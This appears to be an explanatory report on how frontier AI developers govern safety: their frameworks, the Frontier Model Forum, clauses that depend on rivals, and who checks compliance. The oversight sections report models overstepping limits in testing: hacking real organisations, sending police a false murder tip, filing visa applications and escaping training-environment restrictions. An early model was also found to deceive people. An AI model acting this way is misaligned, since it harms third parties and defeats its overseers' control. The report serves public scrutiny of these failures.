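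Supporters reply that scanning helps identify victims, assists police investigations and stops images from spreading further. National governments gave these reasons when they restored the exemption, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*. Kerry Smith, who heads the IWF, called the March vote "a devastating failure" in Daily Sabah's *EU lawmakers reject extension of child abuse detection rules*. O'Keeffe (2026) reports in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* that in December the IWF urged Ireland to get the permanent law agreed without delay.

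These replies answer only part of the objection. With more accurate software, companies would report fewer innocent people, but that would not satisfy someone who thinks no one should search a person's messages unless the police have a reason to suspect that person. The privacy objection is much weaker for public posts, because the user has already shown them to strangers. This may be why the British code and Telegram's agreement with the IWF both cover only public content.

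Platforms can also restrict free expression by removing lawful material by mistake, as Meta did with the Colombian cartoon. Rules on livestreaming could stop people from speaking in the first place. After the Buffalo shooting, Letitia James proposed restrictions including delays on live broadcasts. In *In wake of Buffalo shooting, New York AG’s livestreaming policy recommendations*, the free speech group FIRE argued that her recommendations threatened First Amendment rights.

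Delaying livestreams might well have worked in Buffalo. Twitch needed about two minutes to react, so with a three-minute delay no viewer would have seen the killings or been able to save a copy. But the delay would also affect the more than 8 million people who stream on Twitch each month, almost none of whom are planning an attack. Many talk with their audience as they play, which a three-minute delay would make nearly impossible. Applying the delay only to new or unverified accounts would spare most of them, but it might have missed the Buffalo gunman, who had opened his account in 2017.

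## What have frontier AI developers agreed among themselves, and who is outside?

Frontier AI developers have agreed to each write a safety framework, and six of them warn one another about threats through the Frontier Model Forum. They have not agreed on how dangerous a model may become before its developer has to stop. Some also reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a rival's are weaker, so a company that has made no commitments can give these developers grounds to weaken theirs.

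### What a safety framework contains

A framework normally sets out the capabilities the company would consider dangerous, the tests for them, the safeguards they trigger, and the conditions for stopping.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds. A model is "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and "Critical" if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one. Staff run automated tests, then do slower work such as trials with experts. A High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development, which OpenAI says it will halt until it has worked out which safeguards would be enough. In July 2025 the company treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution,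 although it had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice in this way.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" and also covers models that could manipulate people on a large scale. The company sets an alert threshold below each level so that its tests give a warning before a model reaches it. If a model reaches a level for misuse, staff must write a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), and an internal body must approve the case before general release.

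Both companies choose their own thresholds and decide for themselves whether a model has crossed them. A DNA supplier in the same position would write its own list of sequences of concern and grade its own screening.

In December 2025, METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies that had published frameworks. The number has probably grown, because California law has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026.

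### The Seoul commitments

Most of these frameworks stem from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more signed later. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its threshold.

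That last promise makes no exception for what rivals do. However, each company sets its own threshold, and the commitments have no penalties or enforcement body. All 12 companies on METR's list had signed at Seoul or later, so eight signatories were still not on the list ten months after the deadline. Those eight included Mistral, the leading French developer, and the Chinese company Zhipu.

The signatories therefore agreed on the form of a framework and left its contents to each company, though they may be converging on some of them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes an emerging industry consensus on one core threshold for biological risk.

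### The six members of the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These were still its six members in June 2026. The FMF's *Publications* list, which runs to the end of July 2026, contains no announcement of a new member.

Its conditions for joining are stricter than the Seoul commitments in some ways. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a company must:

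- show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale
- publicly acknowledge their risks and publish guidelines for managing them
- have safety reviews that may delay or suspend a model's deployment
- support outside evaluations and research
- help to pay for the FMF's safety work for at least three years.

The first condition excludes small developers, whatever their safety record. The others resemble the IGSC's admission test, because a company has to provide evidence when it joins, but *Membership* mentions no later check and no procedure for expelling a member that stops meeting the conditions.

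All six board members named in the annual report work for member firms, one for each. The FMF had operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year, which looks like enough to write guidance and run a secure channel but not to test six companies' models. It also manages a separate $12 million research fund, which the founding members and several philanthropists paid for. In November 2025 the fund awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. Earlier grants helped pay for tests that any developer can use, including one that measures how well a model can solve practical problems in a virology laboratory.

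### What the members tell one another

The members spent about a year working out with their lawyers what rivals could legally share before they signed an agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards. One example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent.
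- **Threats** are attempts to break into a model or tamper with it, including details of who is responsible and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern** are things a model can do that might cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon or acting without human control.

Only members may take part in the agreement, which lets them share information but does not require it, so a member could read everyone else's warnings and contribute none of its own. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief published in May, lists nine permitted uses of the shared information, such as improving safeguards and designing safety tests. All nine concern safety or security, so a company may not use a rival's warning to make its own model more capable.

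The first account of results came in February 2026. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which have both harmless and dangerous purposes. The FMF planned to try sharing with other frontier AI companies next, and was still working on this in May.

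The May brief adds that the shared information has led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but neither document gives figures. The public can't learn how many warnings the members exchanged, how many of the six sent any, how quickly anyone fixed a flaw, or whether a fix stopped any misuse. The Frontier Model Forum lists only three public updates on the arrangement, including the original announcement. The Tech Coalition, by contrast, publishes the number of Lantern signals and how many of the enrolled companies shared any.

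Keeping the jailbreaks themselves secret makes sense, because publishing them would help people use them. But publishing a yearly total and the number of members that contributed would reveal very little to an attacker, and would at least show whether members used the channel often or hardly at all.

### Sharing is not the same as reporting

The May brief also distinguishes the channel's purpose, information-sharing, from incident reporting and incident response. In information-sharing, several parties continually warn and learn from one another. Incident reporting means formally notifying a government after a specific event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response means containing the damage.

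The FMF argues that mixing these up would make all of them work less well. If telling a rival about a near miss could trigger a duty to tell a regulator, a company might tell nobody. MITRE's "safe harbor" proposal for DNA orders is based on the same idea. The FMF also warns that an overly broad definition of an incident could overwhelm regulators with reports about minor problems.

These are reasonable points, but the arrangement would keep a lot of evidence private. Governments would hear only of events above a threshold that the companies want to help define. Developers would report near misses mostly through voluntary channels, so a regulator that wanted to know how often safeguards nearly failed would have to rely on what developers chose to tell it.

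### Does commercial interest make sharing easier?

In April 2026 the members' cooperation became more commercial. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the FMF to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. It is often legitimate, but the companies object when a competitor does it on a large scale and in breach of their terms of service.

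Distillation also creates a safety problem. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told Congress that distillation transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards. If the copy's developer then releases it openly, anyone can misuse it without getting past the original company's checks.

Commercial interest probably makes it easier for companies to share warnings about copying. A customer whom Anthropic blocks for copying can open accounts at OpenAI, so each company gains directly from the others' warnings. Sharing a jailbreak mostly benefits rivals and the public, and the company that shares it admits to a flaw. The companies' public disclosures fit this explanation. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, but nobody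 has published a comparable count of shared jailbreaks.

Still, copying can't be the only motive, because the members signed their agreement a year before Bloomberg's story and were exchanging jailbreaks by February 2026.

A commercial motive also creates legal and political difficulties. Competition law is more likely to let companies cooperate against criminals than against a competitor. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows, and said it would be especially valuable for distillation. In China the campaign looks less like a safety measure. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai linked the complaints about copying to arguments for US controls on AI chip exports, which would hold back the same competitors. Chinese developers may be reluctant to join a scheme that treats some of them as the threat.

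### Who is outside, and what they have signed

Companies outside the FMF have often made promises elsewhere. The table compares FMF members with some of the most important outsiders. The White House accord dates from September 2026 and the Paris Call from November.

| Developer | FMF | Seoul commitments | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
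| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zhipu | No | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | No |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in every column. FMF membership doesn't reliably predict what else a company will sign, and some non-members have close business ties with members. For example, in May 2026 Elon Musk folded xAI into the rocket company SpaceX, and Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026) reported the same day that Anthropic would use one of SpaceX's supercomputers.

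The White House accord calls for four layers of control: the company's own safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has no penalties and no timetable, and that Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called it only "a start".

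Ten companies signed the Paris Call, including Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that they promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but set no common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration was too weak. The newest commitments are the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for "responsible development". *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the signatories.

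DeepSeek and Alibaba have signed none of the international documents in the table, but in December 2024 they were among 17 Chinese companies that signed commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance, covering matters such as safety testing, data security and transparency. Counting them as developers with no safety policy would be the same mistake as counting the German DNA companies as a gap in the IGSC's coverage. As with the Seoul commitments, though, signing the Chinese commitments doesn't show whether a company keeps them.

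Both companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't withdraw such a model once people have copies, and users can remove many of its safeguards. Meta and OpenAI, which are FMF members, have also released open-weight models, and the FMF has no published rule on when a member may do so.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may soon also set up the standards body that The Information described. OpenAI confirmed in September that the three were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and are modelling it on FINRA, the industry body that regulates US stockbrokers. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan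 a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has yet set out its enforcement powers.

Its membership is also undecided. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, an account of The Information's story, says that Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be in the first round of evaluations, though the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the body would become a barrier to these competitors. If it starts without them, it will be least involved with open models, which are the hardest to recall.

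### Clauses that depend on rivals

A company that stays outside can weaken promises that others have made, because some frameworks say so explicitly.

OpenAI has the most detailed provision for responding to developers with weaker safeguards. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said more vaguely that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

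The argument for such clauses is that safeguards achieve less when people can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people ask a member's model for dangerous help and its safeguards stop 90. Then a non-member releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, and 80% of the people the member refuses get help from that model instead. The table shows how many of the 100 end up without help, and what happens if the member relaxes its safeguards to stop only 60.

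| | Strong safeguards (stop 90) | Relaxed safeguards (stop 60) | Extra people who get help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival without safeguards | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| One rival without safeguards | 18 | 12 | 6 |

Relaxing the safeguards would have let 30 more people through before the rival's release, but only 6 more afterwards, so the member might conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the risk. Neither developer has broken a promise, because the non-member never made one and the clause allowed the member's change.

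The same rival affects every company with such a clause, so one release could lead several members to relax their safeguards at once. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival offers little reassurance when the rival has no safeguards. If the rival later strengthens its safeguards, by choice or because a law requires it, the members' weaker safeguards will matter much more than when they adopted them. In this example, the harm from relaxing them rises from 6 people back to 30.

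Distillation makes the problem worse because a non-member could use it to copy a member's model without the safeguards. The member could then cite the copy as a reason to relax the safeguards on the original.

DNA companies face the same problem, but the IGSC's protocol does not let members screen less when other companies don't screen. Its members may have less to lose, because turning away a few customers does not put a DNA company years behind its competitors.

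### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. By October 2024, the policy had a clause similar to OpenAI's. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, but it would then publicly disclose the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

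In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the strictest measures are now in the second group. According to Time, Anthropic still promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that it is leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts and to publish regular reports on its models' risks.

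Anthropic gave several reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it did not make sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. The company also said that tests had not produced the clear thresholds it had expected, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company probably could not meet some of the highest security requirements without outside help.

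Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Painter also took the change as evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models.

Another objection is that the promise to pause mattered most when rivals were close, which is the situation Anthropic now excludes. A company loses relatively little by pausing when it is well ahead, but much more when rivals are close, and that is when outsiders most need to know whether it would pause.

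The change also gives non-members more influence than OpenAI's clause does. OpenAI's clause takes effect only after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Under Anthropic's new policy, as Time describes it, a rival may only need to catch up. If Anthropic were ahead and decided that its next model was too dangerous to continue, it would have to delay. But if DeepSeek or xAI drew level the following month, Anthropic's promise to delay would lapse, even though its own model was just as dangerous as before. Anthropic could still choose to wait, and its reports might show how it had reached the decision, but its leaders would judge both how great the risk was and whether the company was still ahead.

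The policy still appears to meet the FMF's membership condition, which requires only that a company's safety reviews "may" delay or suspend deployment. It is harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed in 2024 and which make no exception for a company that has fallen behind.

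## Who checks whether AI developers keep to their safety frameworks?

Developers mostly check themselves. Outside testers see what a developer chooses to show them, scorecards rely heavily on what the developer publishes, and the laws that require large developers to follow their own frameworks are very new. When models misbehaved at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, the company's own staff usually found the problem, sometimes the same day and sometimes months later.

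### Internal review

A developer's staff can see unreleased models, training runs and the logs of what each model did, which is more than any outsider sees. But the staff work for the company whose products they might delay.

Anthropic's searches in the summer of 2026 give an idea of how well this works. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that this prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own records. Staff used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts (records of a model's reasoning and actions) from security tests of its Claude models. They found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

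In August, staff collecting material for the evaluator METR found transcripts that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, looked more closely at 9.2 million, and found nothing else as serious. It acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and that one of its new monitors would still have missed the worst incident.

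Finding a problem also does little good if the people who find it can't stop a release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a US non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule its internal safety advisory group. The index also describes it as unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

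Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management, a role in choosing the company's directors. The trust can also demand an outside audit of Anthropic's risk reports, but had not done so when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### Contracted evaluators

METR and Apollo Research, a British group that tests whether models deceive their users or developers, often examine models before release. They usually need the developer's permission to do this, and a contract may limit what they can publish. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, which removes one of the problems the Gujarat experiment tackled. But a developer can still choose a different evaluator next time.

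Outside evaluators sometimes give unwelcome advice. In 2025 Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it deceived people too readily. The public learned of this advice because Anthropic chose to publish it with the finished model, and Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem.

METR's investigation of the four hacking incidents goes further than an ordinary pre-release test. The agreement gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension, though Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR needs. METR's involvement helped even before the investigation began, since Anthropic found the fourth incident only because it had to assemble the transcripts for METR.

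Most evaluators examine a company's models rather than its conduct. They can measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon, but they can't tell from a test before release whether the company later switches off a safeguard. Checking that would be more like a financial audit and would require continuing access to the company's records.

### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. Taxpayers fund it, so it doesn't depend on developers for money. But it relies on developers' cooperation because it has no legal power to demand access to a model.

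In 2026 AISI tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The model went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI published its findings on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October, along with a further report from AISI.

The public therefore learned of this behaviour from an outside tester, about 11 weeks before the developer published its own analysis. AISI deserves credit for publishing a report that also reflected badly on its own precautions. It had deliberately allowed internet access during the test, as it normally did at the time, and has since changed that practice. Anthropic had supplied the model without the cyber safeguards it uses in general releases, so the nine runs don't show how often customers would encounter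 the same behaviour.

### The AI Safety Index

Outside groups can publish scorecards on AI developers without the developers' permission. For the July 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six areas, from public documents, research papers, test results and the companies' answers to a survey. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

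Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received failing grades.

The table shows the range of grades in each area, from the Future of Life Institute's summary.

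| Area | Indicators | Best grade | Worst grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | F |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | F |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | F |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | F |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | D- |

Companies did worst on existential safety, meaning their plans for keeping very powerful AI under control. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

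The index arguably grades documents more than conduct. More of its indicators concern information sharing than any other area, and its first recommendation to four of the nine companies is to publish a safety framework. A company could raise its score by following that advice without making its models safer. eWeek also cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

The objection is only partly right. The reviewers looked at test results as well as policies, and they criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement even though its written policy on whistleblowers was reasonable. But they had no right to inspect a company's records, so they could see misconduct only if somebody had disclosed it.

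The evidence ends on 3 June, before Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed the hacking incidents. Companies that look hard for problems and publish them will appear to have more of them, so those disclosures do not show that the two highest-ranked companies are the most dangerous.

The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and several of its reviewers have publicly warned about the dangers, so a developer might doubt that the panel was neutral. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, which makes it hard to tell whether one harsh reviewer pulled down an average.

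A newer scorecard tests models directly. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), launched on 1 December, combines four public tests with one of its own to measure how reliably models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. This avoids rewarding companies for paperwork, but a model can refuse the right requests even if its developer skipped steps in its safety framework.

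### Whistleblowers, journalists and victims

Employees can report skipped steps. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush testing of GPT-4o to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. An outside test of the finished model could not have revealed this, because the complaint was about how the company had reached its decision.

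Journalists can also make a company disclose what it already knows. In a security test in May 2026, Google's Gemini model got into the websites of three real companies. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google said the model had stopped each time.

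In the OpenAI case that prompted Anthropic's search, the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI did. Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, but did not name a culprit. Five days later, Hugging Face and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the attack had come from OpenAI's models. Hugging Face is a technology company with the means to investigate an intrusion, which many other victims would not have.

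### How quickly did anyone notice?

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during an automated test. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 or 8 October. The police told the Associated Press that they had not known about the tip until Anthropic contacted them (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Fortune, 2026). They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

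The State Department also did not notice that a model had submitted 20 visa applications through its public website, one in May and 19 in August, until Anthropic told it on 8 October. A department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026) that the department had processed none of them.

OpenAI responded much faster to its own incident. On 20 September, a research model in training got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models the same day and resumed them on 1 October. The press had reported the pause by 27 September, in articles such as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

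| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | By 9 September |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 or 8 October |
| OpenAI research model | 20 September | Same day | By 27 September |

In the police case, discovery took 72 days and notification took another nine or ten. Philadelphia police called the combined delay "unacceptable". Anthropic said in its report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), that the cases had minimal real-world effect. That seems fair for a tip that went to a spam folder, but Anthropic was lucky that it did. If the police had believed the tip, they could have spent weeks on a false lead before anyone at the company knew.

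Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that, after an earlier pause in August, OpenAI had introduced monitors designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then have another 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm, or they must stop the run. The same-day pause is consistent with that rule but doesn't prove that OpenAI met the one-hour limit. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed during the response.

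The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because a model that leaves a closed training environment is easier to detect than one that fills in a form on a website it was allowed to visit. The companies also supplied most of the information in both timelines. An outsider can confirm when the police received a tip but not when an employee first saw the transcript.

Both companies then restricted internet access. Anthropic turned it off for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. OpenAI ended live access during frontier training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). OpenAI also used its strongest models to look for remaining weaknesses, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists further gaps the models found.

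The White House responded to Anthropic's disclosure on 9 October by telling all AI companies to report incidents immediately and repair any harm. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, said this was "not optional", but Curi and colleagues note that it named no penalty. Companies also can't report incidents they haven't found. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. Transluce would probably gain work if such verification were required, but the dates support his argument.

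### What the laws require

Three laws give public authorities a role in checking whether AI developers keep to their safety frameworks. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to follow California's law more closely, takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and following a code of practice is one way for them to comply.

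| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Much the same companies | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, normally those trained with over 10²⁵ operations |
| Framework | Published and reviewed yearly | Published | Given to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where needed |
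| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start of enforcement | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 for fines |

SB 53 makes a large developer's framework binding, so California can penalise the developer for breaking its own rules. The developer can still write weak rules or change them. According to the National Law Review, it must publish the revised framework within 30 days of any material change.

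The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) explains that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company with the full duties, and 0.01% for a company with $10 billion in revenue. The EU could fine the larger company up to $300 million, which is much more likely to affect a decision about whether to delay a product.

The reporting deadline would not have helped the Philadelphia police. A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and Anthropic notified the police within ten. The false tip also probably wasn't a "critical safety incident", because the law uses that term mainly for physical harm and signs of catastrophic risk. A company that looks for problems less often faces fewer deadlines, so the rule does not reward thorough monitoring.

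The public will learn little from individual reports. Under *SB 53*, large developers submit confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and public-records law does not apply to those summaries or to incident reports. From January 2027 the state's emergency office must publish anonymised totals, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports, according to ZwillGen, another law firm. The totals will help, but readers won't be able to tell whether ten incidents happened at one company or at ten.

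SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, and an employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees. These protections may matter more than the fines, since an employee can report a broken rule that no outside test would reveal.

New York's law will create an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee AI developers, so someone other than a prosecutor will read their safety frameworks. The office has not started work, so it has no enforcement record yet.

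Developers can't avoid any of these laws by refusing to sign a pledge. In Europe, Meta declined to sign the code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the act's requirements, and can expect more questions from the AI Office. This is less harsh on companies that don't sign than a ban would be, but it doesn't let them skip the requirements as a purely voluntary scheme would.

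OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to deal with these laws. The company also has an older, separate Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently and go beyond what the law requires. In a dispute, OpenAI could perhaps argue that only the newer document is legally binding. A court or regulator would then have to decide whether a company can exempt its strictest promises from legal enforcement.

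The federal government could still override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and asked for federal legislation to override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 continues to apply unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary federal framework, which would not replace a state's power to impose penalties.

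### Has a developer broken its own framework?

The first public dispute under SB 53 began in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that because of that rating, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

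OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests and its experts' judgement indicated this one could not. It told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI kept to its framework, because OpenAI wrote the rule, decided what it meant, and ran the tests it used to conclude that the rule didn't cover the model. Its reading could be right, but a company that wanted clear limits would have written the condition into the framework before needing to rely on it. There appears to be no public record of a penalty under SB 53.

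Anthropic disclosed its own failure. The Next Web reported that the company had run 133 million chats with contractors while filters meant to prevent help with biological weapons were off. Anthropic said it publishes such failures partly to prompt other developers to check for them. An outsider would have had little chance of finding this failure, so punishing Anthropic heavily for disclosing it might discourage other companies from disclosing theirs.

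The same article describes a harder problem, which is that a developer can change the framework itself. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people, but it now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says in its risk report that its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The old wording might have triggered stricter safeguards. There may be good scientific reasons for the change, but an auditor who checked only the current framework would find nothing wrong.

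### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its promise to pause unilaterally. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

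This is the kind of public sanction that King and Lenox thought outsiders should impose. Anthropic markets itself partly on its reputation for safety, and The Next Web noted that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bad publicity at that point could cost it more than California's $1 million penalty, though nobody has yet shown that customers or investors reacted.

The statement is weak evidence that Anthropic broke its framework. The signatories did not inspect the company's records, and the decision they criticised was already public. Their number shows how widely people share the view, but people who all read the same announcement have not each checked the company independently. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably had different reasons for signing.

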